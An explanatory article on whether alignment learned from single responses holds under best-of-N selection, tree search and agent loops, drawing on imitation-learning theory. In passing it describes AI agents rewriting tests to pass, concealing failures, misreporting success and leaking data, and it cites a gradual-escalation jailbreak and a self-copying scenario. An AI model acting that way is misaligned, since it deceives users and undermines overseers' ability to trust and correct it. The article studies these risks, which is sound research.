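# Whether alignment learned under plain sampling holds under search and scaffolding

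## Plain sampling, search and agent loops

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then put it through further stages meant to make it help with ordinary requests, refuse dangerous ones and avoid deceiving people. These later stages, called alignment training, mostly work on single responses, which a person or another program judges. Products often use the model differently. The software around it may generate fifty answers and keep one, or let the model run commands on a computer for an hour, with each result feeding into the next command. Whether behaviour learned from training on single responses holds in these other uses is an open question in AI safety.

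As an example, a model has to fix a bug that lets anyone log in to a website by leaving the password field empty. It is given the site's repository, the folder that holds its code. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a similar task. The task comes with two tests, one checking that the site rejects an empty password and the other that it rejects a missing one.

A model that misreads the code and writes a patch (a set of edits) that leaves the hole open has failed in competence. If it could have repaired the login but rewrote the tests to make them pass instead, the failure is one of alignment. Most research on search and agents counts solved tasks, which measures competence, and a gain in competence is weak evidence about alignment.

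### Plain sampling

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens produced so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until a stopping token comes up. The probability of a whole response y, made of tokens y₁ to y_T, is therefore a product:

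π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Plain sampling means drawing one response token by token and using it as it is. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways to get text out of a trained model, calls this ancestral sampling. Developers often adjust the temperature, which divides the model's token scores before they become probabilities. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always takes the top one. At any temperature, the software still produces a single response and doesn't choose among alternatives.

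The symbol π stands for the policy, which is the reinforcement learning term for the model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs or actions, given what it has seen so far. For the login fault, a policy might put most of its probability on patches that reject both kinds of bad password, some on patches that overlook the missing field, and very little on patches that tamper with the tests. Someone who samples a single patch usually won't see one that tampers with the tests.

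### What alignment training optimises

The simplest form of alignment training is fine-tuning on good examples. Developers collect prompts with responses they approve of and adjust the model to make those responses more likely, by maximising the average of log π(y | x) over the collection. Because of the product above, this amounts to raising the probability of each token in the good response, given the tokens before it in the example rather than tokens the model generated.

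Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts instead from people's judgements of which responses they prefer. Developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements as a number r(x, y), and then adjust the policy to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where E is the average over responses y drawn from π, and π_ref is the model as it stood before this stage. The second term is a penalty for moving away from π_ref, and the number β sets its weight. KL divergence is the usual measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

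KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = Σ π(y | x) × log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

with the sum running over all possible responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart. A policy that always gave one particular response, where π_ref gave it one time in a hundred, would have moved log 100, or about 4.6 nats. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, argue that the penalty lets the model keep the core abilities it already had while it acquires new behaviour.

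The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the probability of each response under π_ref by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. A response with a low reward becomes rarer but keeps some probability as long as π_ref gave it any.

Both methods are concerned with one draw at a time. A bad response that turns up once in ten thousand draws barely changes the average reward unless its own reward is extremely low. A draw can also be an entire agent run. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, describe reinforcement learning in which the model works through a whole software task and receives a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it does not. Models can therefore be trained on agent work, but this kind of reward is for solving the task, and it covers good conduct only where the check happens to test for it.

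### Drawing many and keeping one

Best-of-N means drawing N responses to the same prompt and keeping the one that a selector scores highest. The selector can be a reward model, a verifier (a model trained to predict whether an answer is correct), a set of tests, or a person. *TreeBoN* (2024) describes best-of-N as an algorithm that generates the N responses independently and uses a reward model as the selector. The model that generates the responses does not change. For the login fault, the software would put the issue report and the relevant files into a prompt, draw fifty patches, run the tests on each, score the ones that pass, and keep the one with the highest score.

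Real systems add stages around this core. Agentless Mini, the scaffold in *SWE-RL* (2025), first prompts the model several times to name the files likely to contain the fault. It then samples many repairs based on the full text of those files and has the model write tests meant to reproduce the fault. Anthropic has used selectors in sequence for some of its published bug-fixing scores. According to the trade publication R&D World, the company sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose from the rest. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* objected that some scores obtained with such selection came from a version that users could not get.

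A selector is always a proxy for the user's judgment. Welleck and colleagues describe two steps of approximation, in which a score approximates a reward and the reward approximates what the user would accept. For example, the two login tests try only two inputs, so a patch that blocked exactly those two but still accepted a password made of a single space would pass both tests.

Tree search applies the selector earlier and more often. Instead of waiting for finished responses, the software extends several partial ones:

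1. It samples a few possible next steps from the model.
2. The selector estimates, for each partial result, how likely it is to end well.
3. The software continues the promising ones and drops the others or sets them aside.
4. It repeats this until one of them is complete.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial results at every stage. Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used, can return to an earlier point and estimate its value by playing forward from it. In the repository, a step might be opening the login code, searching for the password check or editing a line. *DARS* (2025), a coding system built on tree search, samples three actions at each point where it expands the tree.

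Branching of this kind requires the software to return to an earlier state, which is easy with text and hard with a running computer. Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*. A bug-fixing agent may start background processes that can't be saved and restored. Replaying its commands from the beginning is slow and may lead to a different state, because timing and outside systems vary. The paper therefore uses two forms of search that don't require restoring an intermediate state. In one-step lookahead, the software samples several candidate actions, a trained critic estimates the value of each, and only the highest-rated one runs, so the results of the others remain unknown. In trajectory selection, the agent completes the task several times from a fresh start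 and the critic picks one of the finished runs, which is best-of-N applied to whole runs instead of responses. The two methods can be combined.

### The agent loop and its scaffold

An agent loop is a cycle in which the model acts through tools, receives the result and acts again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version in OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, then samples the model. If the output is a request to use a tool, such as a command to list the files in a folder, the software runs it, appends the request and result to the prompt, and samples again. The cycle ends when the model produces a message to the user instead of a tool request.

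An agent can fix bugs with only a few tools. The agent in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has shell commands, an edit command that replaces a range of lines, search utilities, and a submit command that ends the run. With these, a model facing the login fault might find the code that checks passwords, write a small script that logs in with an empty password, see the login succeed, edit the check, run the script again and submit. Anthropic described a similar run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, that took 12 steps. Other tasks took the same model more than 100 turns.

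At turn t, the model draws an action a_t from π(· | s_t), where s_t is the history of the original request, every earlier action and every result that came back. Each turn can still be plain sampling, but the text the model is conditioned on has changed, and by the thirtieth turn most of it may result from the model's own actions. The history is also not always a faithful record, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation grows past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items.

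The scaffold is the prompts, tools and code around the model that turn it into a deployed system. Usage is unsettled. Anthropic treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as the same thing, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory the model works from, and "harness" for the code that runs the loop. The wider sense is more convenient here because a change to either part can alter what the system does. Anthropic holds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together.

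### How deployment departs from training

Balashankar and colleagues write T for the procedure that turns the policy's output distribution, π, into the distribution of outputs that people finally use, T(π). Under plain sampling the two distributions are the same. Under best-of-N, T(π) is the distribution of selected outputs, which can be quite different from π. Zainullina and colleagues use a parallel notion, the "inference operator", which gives a distribution over whole runs of an agent, and T(π) can also cover that case. Alignment training adjusts π, but users and anyone else the system affects get outputs from T(π).

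Behavior under plain sampling differs from behavior under search and scaffolding for three reasons, the most visible of which is selection. Training scores typical samples, while best-of-N and tree search return whichever sample the selector ranked highest, even if it is atypical. If the selector checks only that the tests pass, a patch that passes by tampering with the tests ranks as high as a real fix.

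An agent can also go wrong without any selection, because it works from a history it wrote itself. Suppose the model wrongly decides at turn 3 that another part of the site already checks for empty passwords. Every later turn then has that mistake in its prompt. Li and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on a teacher's runs shows the model only the situations the teacher got into, and a competent teacher would seldom have got into this one. Researchers disagree about how quickly such errors build up over a long run. Reinforcement learning on the model's own runs removes this mismatch between training and use, at least for tasks like those it covers.

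With tools, a model whose alignment was learned in conversation also reads error logs, other people's code and perhaps web pages, any of which might contain misleading instructions. It can also act by issuing commands. In conversation a model declines a harmful request by saying so, but in a repository it has to avoid issuing the harmful command, perhaps halfway through an otherwise legitimate job. Sandboxes restrict what commands can touch, but they may not cover every tool. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and that tools from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

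Selection, self-written history and unfamiliar input can each occur alone. Best-of-N on a trivia question involves only selection, a long conversation without tools only self-written history, and a single answer about a pasted error log only unfamiliar input. A bug-fixing agent with one-step lookahead has all three at once, so a failure there may be hard to trace to its cause. The cause matters because the remedies differ. A better selector doesn't help an agent that draws one action at a time, for example, and more examples of tool use won't fix a reward model that prefers the wrong patch. For selection, developers can improve the selector or train the model to account for the selection step. For self-written histories, they can train the model on situations that its own behaviour produced. For unfamiliar inputs and actions, they can add training examples that involve tools and set tighter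 limits on what the tools can do.

Researchers hold three views about what to expect. The first is that agent loops put a model in situations its training did not cover, where small errors lead to larger ones. The second is that well-learned behaviour carries over to loops and tools, much as a model's other abilities do. The third is that the main danger is search, which can pick out rare bad outputs, or outputs that exploit a flaw in the selector, from a model that behaves well on nearly every single draw. These views differ on which cause dominates, so a researcher may hold parts of several. For example, she might trust a well-trained model in a long agent run but distrust the output selected as best from a thousand draws.

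## The view that loops reach situations training did not cover

The theory behind this view comes from imitation learning, the study of programs that learn a task by copying an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, records what the expert did in each situation and trains the learner to predict it. Fine-tuning a language model on approved responses is a form of behaviour cloning.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a driving game in which a person steers a car around a track and a simple model learns to turn each screen image into a steering angle. The model's predictions are accurate even on images held out of training, but when the model steers, the car soon leaves the road. Once the model steers a little differently from the person, the car drifts from the middle of the road and the screen shows a view that rarely appeared while the person was driving. The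 model is more likely to err on an unfamiliar view, and another error takes the car further out. Researchers call this difference between the situations in training and those in use covariate shift.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Take a task of T steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost when policy π carries out the task. Write π* for the expert. Let ε_t be the probability that the learner's action at step t differs from the expert's, in the situations the expert would have reached by then, and let ε be the average of ε_t over all T steps. Developers can estimate ε from the expert's records alone. The theorem is

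J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, sketch the reasoning, which is simplest for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation:

1. Until the learner first departs from the expert, it is in situations the expert would also have reached. The probability that the first departure comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t.
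2. After a departure, nothing in the training data constrains the learner. At worst it pays the full cost of 1 at step t and at every later step, which makes T − t + 1.
3. The expected extra cost is then at most T × ε₁ + (T − 1) × ε₂ + … + 1 × ε_T.
4. No multiplier in that sum exceeds T, and ε₁ + … + ε_T equals Tε, so the total is at most T × Tε = T²ε.

Suppose an agent works for 50 turns with a 1% chance of error on each. If a mistake spoils only the turn on which it happens, the agent loses an average of 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 turns. If the first mistake spoils that turn and every later one, the average loss is the sum of 0.01 × 0.99^(t−1) × (51 − t) over the 50 turns, or about 10.9 turns. The second loss is more than twenty times the first, even though the error rate in the expert's situations is the same.

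| Turns (T), with ε = 0.01 | Turns lost if recovery is immediate | Turns lost if the first error spoils the rest | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37.2 | 100 |

The bound in the last column is higher because it allows for errors that come at the worst time. A learner that errs on turn 1 in half of its runs and never afterwards also averages a 1% error rate over 50 turns, but it would lose all 50 turns in those runs.

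Losses of this order occur in constructed examples. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite one by Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts a sequence from its own earlier predictions. His formula gives about 9.4 mistakes for T = 50 and ε = 0.01. Losses on real tasks may be smaller. Bagnell suggests reading T as an effective horizon, meaning how long a mistake can keep having effects, which may be much shorter than the task. More recent theory also finds conditions under which behaviour cloning does not get worse with T at all, and the view that well-learned behaviour carries over draws on this work.

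### Training on the learner's own situations

More demonstrations of the same kind don't necessarily help. Ross and colleagues tested this in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A model trained to imitate a person's steering fell just as often however many laps it learned from, because the laps were all much alike and taught it little about recovering from mistakes. It fell three or four times per lap, according to Bagnell.

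Their remedy is Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first learner trains on the record.
2. The current learner performs the task, and the software records every situation it gets into.
3. The expert states what the right action would have been in each of those situations. The learner's own actions still take effect, and the expert's answers serve only as labels.
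4. The newly labelled situations join all the data gathered so far, and a new learner trains on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, after which the developers keep the learner that performs best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions so that a poor learner doesn't fill the data with hopeless positions. After 15 rounds with one lap of data each, the DAgger driver no longer fell off the track.

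In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle because it had no example of what to do there. The player trained with DAgger reached the same position during training, received the correct action for it and learned to get free.

The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where the learner reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess as a clue to the next. Behaviour cloning got 83.6% of characters right and DAgger 85.5%. The previous guess is only a small part of the learner's input, so a wrong guess has a limited effect. A long agent run is the opposite case, because the agent's own actions shape most of its history.

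These are all results about competence, as are those of Li and colleagues, who have adapted DAgger to coding agents.

### Recoverability

DAgger's guarantee depends on how much a single wrong action costs if everything after it is done well. Let μ be the largest amount that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A task with a small μ is recoverable. For the best learner π̂ that DAgger produces, the bound is

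J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + μTε_N + O(1)

where ε_N is the lowest error rate that any single policy could achieve on the situations from all N rounds, and O(1) stands for a constant that doesn't grow with T. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to μT.

The factor μT comes from imagining the task handed from the expert to the learner one step at a time. At first the expert takes every step, then the learner takes the first step, then the first two, and so on until it takes all T. Each handover changes one action, in a situation the learner has reached, and the expert finishes the task. The cost rises by at most μ if the learner's action differs from the expert's, and otherwise stays the same. Over all T handovers, the cost therefore rises by at most μ times the expected number of disagreements, which is μTε if ε is the error rate in the situations the learner reaches. DAgger trains on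 those situations to make that rate small.

The proof also requires conditions on the training method that large neural networks don't meet. Bagnell reports that the method still works remarkably well in practice.

With T = 50 and an error rate of 0.01, the bound on the extra loss (leaving out the constant) is 0.5 if μ is 1 and 2.5 if μ is 5. If μ is 50, it is 25, the same as for behaviour cloning. A fall in the kart game does limited harm because the software puts the kart back in the middle of the track. An agent that deletes the only copy of a customer database, or sends money to an account it can't recover it from, has no such reset. Even if a perfect expert took over on the next turn, the damage would remain for the rest of the task. That makes μ about as large as T, so μTε becomes about T²ε and DAgger's bound is no better than the one for behaviour cloning. Labels for the situations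 after a deletion can teach an agent to stop and report what happened, but they can't restore the data. DAgger might still help in practice by collecting labels for the moments just before such an action, but its guarantee doesn't cover that benefit.

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no learner can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can consult the expert during its own runs. In their construction, every step carries a small risk of entering a situation not seen in training, from which the learner may never recover. They add that real tasks usually have more structure.

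For irreversible harm, the chance of at least one wrong action may be a better measure than the number of lost turns. At a 1% error rate per turn, that chance over 50 turns is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%, even if errors don't compound. This risk matters when an agent can make payments, even if it recovers perfectly from its other errors.

### Exposure bias in text generation

Researchers on text generation had met the same problem by 2015, because their models were trained on correct text but in use had to continue their own output. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) warned in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that an early mistake can leave the model in a state it never met in training, where mistakes multiply. Their method randomly chooses at each token during training whether to show the model the correct previous token or one the model generated,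 and it uses the model's own tokens more often as training goes on.

On image captions, replacing some of the training tokens with the model's own raised a score for overlap with human-written captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Using random tokens instead gave 29.2, so some of the benefit came from practice at continuing from faulty text of any kind. A model that saw only its own tokens from the start scored 11.2, because it had too little to learn from.

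*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) named the problem exposure bias and identified a flaw in the coin-flipping remedy. The training target is always the next word of the reference sentence, whatever the model has written so far. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the target is a second "walk". DAgger avoids this because its expert looks at the actual situation before answering, but a fixed collection of text has no such expert. Ranzato and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning on whole generated sentences.

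The same flaw could affect training data for agents. A good agent's action on turn 13 of a clean run may be the wrong one to copy if the model has already deleted a file by turn 13 of its own run.

Later studies disagree about how serious exposure bias is. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that the mismatch lowers quality only to a limited degree, that the loss doesn't grow as the preceding text gets longer, and that the models partly recover by themselves. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) found that errors do accumulate and worsen the text, and that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts existing text, misses the effect. Both papers measured writing quality in models much weaker than current ones. Writing may also be an easy case, because a sensible sentence can usually follow a clumsy one. This corresponds to a small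 μ in the DAgger bound, while μ is much larger for some shell commands.

Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about fine-tuning in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*. They argue that each training example implies that every earlier step was correct, so the model never practises recovering from errors. When its reasoning goes wrong, they argue, it fails to notice and builds on the mistake. Theirs is a position paper, and the argument still needs to be tested on how agents behave.

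### The expert, the error and the cost in alignment

When a model is fine-tuned on approved responses, the expert is whoever wrote them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has no demonstrations, so we have to imagine an expert who always does what the raters would most approve of. An error is an action that the expert would reject as bad conduct, such as rewriting a test to make it pass, reading private files that the task doesn't require, or reporting a failed fix as a success. The cost of an error is the harm it does to the user or anyone else. An honest attempt at a patch that doesn't work is an error of competence and doesn't count here.

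Mistakes of competence can still lead to misconduct. Suppose the agent working on the login fault wrongly decides on turn 3 that another part of the site already rejects empty passwords. By turn 30, its history is a long series of failed patches. An able expert would have finished by turn 12, so the expert's record contains no example of what an honest agent does when it is stuck and could end the job by tampering with the tests. Past misconduct might also make further misconduct more likely, because a model that has concealed one failure can't give an accurate final report without admitting to the concealment.

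The theorem allows for this kind of cascade but doesn't show that it happens. It only sets an upper bound on the cost, and an aligned model may stay well below it if it is as reliably honest on turn 30 as on turn 1. The analogy is also loose. People disagree more about good conduct than about how to steer a kart, so ε has no single value. The theorem also caps the cost of each step at 1, which suits lost time better than a leaked medical record.

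Much alignment training already uses the model's own responses, which removes exposure bias within a response. Over several turns, whether this bias is removed depends on where the earlier turns come from. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, distinguish reinforcement learning on stored conversations, in which the model writes only the next reply, from reinforcement learning in which it writes its side of the whole conversation. For stored conversations, they derive a bound of the same quadratic form, in which a deviation on turn i counts once for each remaining turn. Their example is a mathematics tutor that makes a small mistake on its first turn. The student points it out or gets confused, the conversation no longer resembles any in the logs, and the tutor has never practised correcting such a mistake.

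### Inputs that differ before any error

The tools, instructions and files that a scaffold supplies can also put a chat-trained model in a situation its training didn't cover on turn 1, before it has made any errors. Ross and Bagnell's theorem doesn't apply to this case because it assumes that the learner and the expert start in the same place and act in the same environment. Under that assumption, it uses the learner's error rate in the expert's situations to limit how far the learner's own errors can carry it away from them. If the expert only answered questions in chat, a model could have an error rate ε of zero there and any error rate at all in a repository.

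Wang and colleagues prove a second result that partly fills the gap. When a model trains against a simulated user, the difference between its results in simulation and with real people also has a quadratic limit, which depends on how much the simulated replies differ from real ones on each turn. This limit is useful when the simulator is nearly right, but a chat window and a computer with a shell differ so much that the limit would exceed the largest possible difference in results.

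Some changes come only after release. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists tools whose interfaces change over time, stored memories that go out of date, adversaries who adapt, and histories longer than any in training. All of these can arise even if the model makes no errors. Training on the model's own runs, as DAgger does, would help only if those runs took place under similar conditions.

### Four differences between chat and agent use

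Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, make the fullest case that chat and agent use differ too much for conduct to carry over reliably. Their main target is safety tests that describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. In one example, the model is a babysitter who must choose between exposing the child to something lethal and keeping the child safe. They then extend the argument to alignment training, which they say has the same defect because its standard methods mostly compare two written answers to one short prompt. They compare chat with agent use along four dimensions.

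The inputs an agent sees in deployment can differ in form from those in tests, even when the facts are the same. A test question might state outright that the model will be replaced tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself. In deployment, those facts might be scattered across a company's chat messages about lunch, a cheerful email about a new model version, a fire-safety policy and a file of deployment instructions. The agent would have to piece them together, with no sign that it faced a moral choice. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point to evidence that models often change their answers when a prompt is reworded in ways that don't affect its meaning.

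An agent's outputs differ because its text turns into actions. A harmful result may come from a series of actions that each look harmless, so training that scores one answer at a time has nothing obvious to penalise.

The third difference, continual interaction with an environment, is the only one that involves compounding. The paper cites work in which models made more mistakes when their earlier responses already contained some. It also cites an attack that wore down GPT-4's refusals by gradually escalating over a conversation, which succeeded 56% of the time.

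The model's internal processing also differs, because scaffolds prompt it to plan, break tasks into parts and consult stored notes. In one cited experiment, such a scaffold raised success on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%.

The evidence for this view is uneven. The puzzle result, like several others its proponents cite, shows only that scaffolds change what models can do. Some of the evidence on conduct even favours the scaffolded setting. Training models to reason through written safety rules before they answer made them more resistant to attack, so extra processing can improve conduct as well as damage it. More direct evidence for the view is that models often carry out harmful requests as agents that they refuse in chat, and that standard training on human feedback made one misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agentic tasks. The view's proponents call this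 evidence preliminary and say that the usual size of the gap is unknown.

The four differences are real, but each matters only if good conduct depends on what changes. Someone who expects well-learned behaviour to carry over can accept all four and still reply that a model that has learned not to deceive people will not start because it has access to a shell. The strongest version of the argument is that good behaviour in chat is not enough to establish good behaviour in an agent. Training the model in one scaffold would not settle the question either, because other companies build their own scaffolds around a released model, and it may behave differently in those.

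### Failures the view predicts

If the view is right, several kinds of failure should appear in experiments:

- Misconduct per turn rises during a run. A constant risk on each turn would also make long runs more dangerous in total, so the test is whether turn 40 is worse than turn 4.
- A mistake planted in an otherwise clean history makes further mistakes more likely, including mistakes of conduct.
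- The same model treats the same request differently on its first turn when the scaffold changes.
- More chat examples improve conduct in chat and do little for agent runs, just as more laps from the expert did nothing for the kart.
- Misconduct is most common where a capable expert seldom goes, for instance after many failed attempts or halfway through a botched job.
- Training on the model's own runs reduces these failures, but the benefit is least certain where one action can do permanent damage.

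Experiments can miss such failures if they examine only the end of a run. *SafeEvolve* (2026) notes that harmful tool use and leaks of private data may leave no trace in the agent's final response. The login agent could copy a customer's password into a public log on turn 9 and still submit a correct patch and a polite summary.

The first two predictions concern drift from the model's own errors, and the third concerns only the scaffold, so the results could support some predictions and not others. A model might behave differently in every new scaffold but be no worse on turn 40 than on turn 1. That would be evidence against compounding errors, but not against the argument about unfamiliar inputs.

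## The view that well-learned behaviour carries over

The quadratic bound is still a standard reference in research on agents. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on training models to use websites, cites it as the classic reason a teacher's demonstrations may not be enough. People who expect good behaviour to carry over can point to a newer mathematical result showing that a model's own errors don't have to grow with the square of the run's length. They also argue, less formally, that a model with sound principles or a stable character will act on them in settings its training never covered.

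### Counting bad runs instead of bad steps

The mathematical result comes from *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), which studies behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss. For each recorded expert action a in situation s, the loss is log(1/π(a | s)), which is small if the learner gave that action a high probability. Language models train on this loss both when they learn to predict the next token and when they are fine-tuned on approved responses. The older analysis instead counted the steps on which the learner and expert differ.

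Foster and colleagues write H for the number of steps, called T in the earlier bound, and they measure reward instead of cost. The total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, and the learner's regret is the expert's expected reward minus its own. Π is the set of policies the learner could end up with, and n is the number of expert runs it trains on. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the argument goes as follows:

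1. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the environment's responses. The learner has no influence on how the environment responds to a given action, so minimising the log loss over all steps selects the policy that makes the recorded runs, taken whole, most likely.
2. Standard statistical theory then limits how far the learner's distribution over runs, P̂, can be from the expert's, P*. The measure is the squared Hellinger distance, D² = Σ (√P̂ − √P*)², summed over all possible runs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no run in common. With probability at least 1 − δ, D² is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, where |Π| is the number of policies in Π. H does not appear.
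3. Let ρ be the probability that learner and expert disagree at least once during a run. Up to the first disagreement their runs are the same, so ρ has the same value whichever of them is acting. It is at most 4D².
4. A run without a disagreement earns what the expert would earn, and a run with one loses at most R. Regret is therefore at most Rρ, which is of order R log|Π|/n.

The extra factor of H disappears because ρ is measured per run instead of per step. The learner that errs on turn 1 in half of its 50-turn runs has an error rate of only 1% per step, but it can lose 25 turns on average. If 1% of runs contain any error, the average loss is at most 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 turns.

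This proof doesn't require the learner to recover from mistakes, since step 4 allows a single mistake to ruin the run. It also doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, because an agent that errs on 1% of its turns still faces the losses they calculated. It does change the estimate of how many demonstrations it takes to make whole runs reliable, which is what matters for irreversible harm.

### How regret depends on length

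The result is strongest for learners that share parameters across steps. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, uses the same weights at every step, so a run of H steps gives it H examples of one rule. A learner with separate parameters for each step must learn H rules, and log|Π| grows in proportion to H.

It also matters whether rewards are sparse or dense. They are sparse if R stays the same however long the run is, as when a coding agent gets a reward of 1 if the tests pass at the end. They are dense if every step can give a reward of up to 1, which makes R equal to H. The table omits constants. In it, L is log|Π|, and L₁ is the same quantity for the policies available at a single step.

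| Regret with a deterministic expert | Parameters shared across steps | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse rewards | R × L / n | H × R × L₁ / n |
| Dense rewards (R = H) | H × L / n | H² × L₁ / n |

With dense rewards, doubling the task length doubles a learner's regret if it shares parameters and quadruples it if it doesn't.

This weakens the theoretical case for DAgger. Foster and colleagues prove that, with shared parameters and dense rewards, no method can improve on the order H × L / n for every set of policies, even if it consults the expert during its own runs and the task is highly recoverable. Earlier theory found an advantage in consulting the expert because it considered learners with a separate rule for each step.

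They still expect DAgger to help in practice, for reasons unrelated to length. In one of their constructed examples, the expert's first action follows a pattern so complicated that learning to copy it takes a great many runs, but learning to correct a wrong first action at the second step is easy. DAgger learns the correction, while a learner with only the expert's records has to learn the complicated pattern. Similarly, a coding agent might never learn to search a repository as a good engineer does, but still learn to back out when it has gone the wrong way.

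### Experts whose choices vary

People who write approved responses don't always answer the same prompt in the same way. Two runs by such an expert would often disagree with each other, so ρ is no longer a useful measure. Foster and colleagues instead obtain a regret of order

√(σ² × L / n) + R × L / n

leaving out logarithmic factors. The variance σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices change the reward to be expected, and it never exceeds R². With sparse rewards, length still adds nothing.

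With dense rewards, the first term can be as large as H × √(L / n), so the number of demonstrations needed to keep regret at a fixed level can again grow with H², though it grows only with H if the expert is deterministic. Foster and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method avoids the quadratic growth, including methods that consult the expert. The growth becomes linear again if no single action can change the expected reward by more than a fixed amount, which is close to the recoverability condition for DAgger.

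This may matter less for conduct than for quality. Suppose the reward measures only conduct, and an engineer words the login fix in a hundred different ways but never tampers with the tests. None of this variation affects the reward, so σ² is 0 and the first term vanishes. The variation still makes the engineer harder to imitate, because L has to be large enough to cover it.

Foster and colleagues apply the formula to language models by treating each token as an action. They conclude that the compounding errors seen in generated text probably come from the architecture, the data or the optimisation, and that next-token prediction is not fundamentally at fault.

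### Experiments on control tasks and brackets

To test the theory, they recorded runs by an expert network and trained a new network of the same design to imitate it. They scaled the rewards so that longer runs didn't count for more. They varied the run length from 50 to 500 steps in a simulation where a stick figure walks to the right and in the Atari game Beamrider. As runs got longer, regret stayed about the same for the walker and fell slightly in Beamrider, possibly because longer runs contain more data. In a simple driving task, regret rose a little with length.

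The text task was to complete a string of three kinds of brackets, closing each in the right order. Both expert and imitator were small transformers, and regret clearly rose with length. Foster and colleagues explain that longer strings require a more complex policy, which makes L larger. They show that a measure based on the size of the expert's weights rose much more with length in the bracket task than in the driving task. The explanation is plausible, but the measure is only a rough stand-in for L. Long agent tasks may resemble the bracket task more than the walking task, since a longer job often takes more than repeating a short one.

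They also compared the log loss with an older choice, squared error, on walking and driving. The two losses did about equally well, so these experiments don't show that the flat regret comes from the log loss. All four tasks measure competence.

### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem assumes that Π contains the expert. The experiments met this condition by giving the imitator the same design as the expert, but a small model trained on a large one's output may not meet it. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that Foster also worked on, gives examples in which the best policy in Π is at a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the expert, but next-token prediction learns one at a squared distance of order ε²H. Ignoring constants, a squared distance of 0.001 could grow to 0.1 over 100 steps.

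They prove that every training objective that sums a loss over steps has this weakness, including those used in DAgger-style methods. Another statistical method avoids it in principle but is impractical to compute. Scaffolds could create such a mismatch themselves, for example by replacing a long history with a summary, as Codex does. The model may then lack facts that an expert with the full record would have acted on.

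Continuous actions, such as the forces a robot applies, pose a different problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that errors with such actions can grow exponentially whatever the learning procedure. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), the growth is only linear under certain conditions on the learner and on the stability of the system. This objection applies less to language models because they choose from a finite list of tokens.

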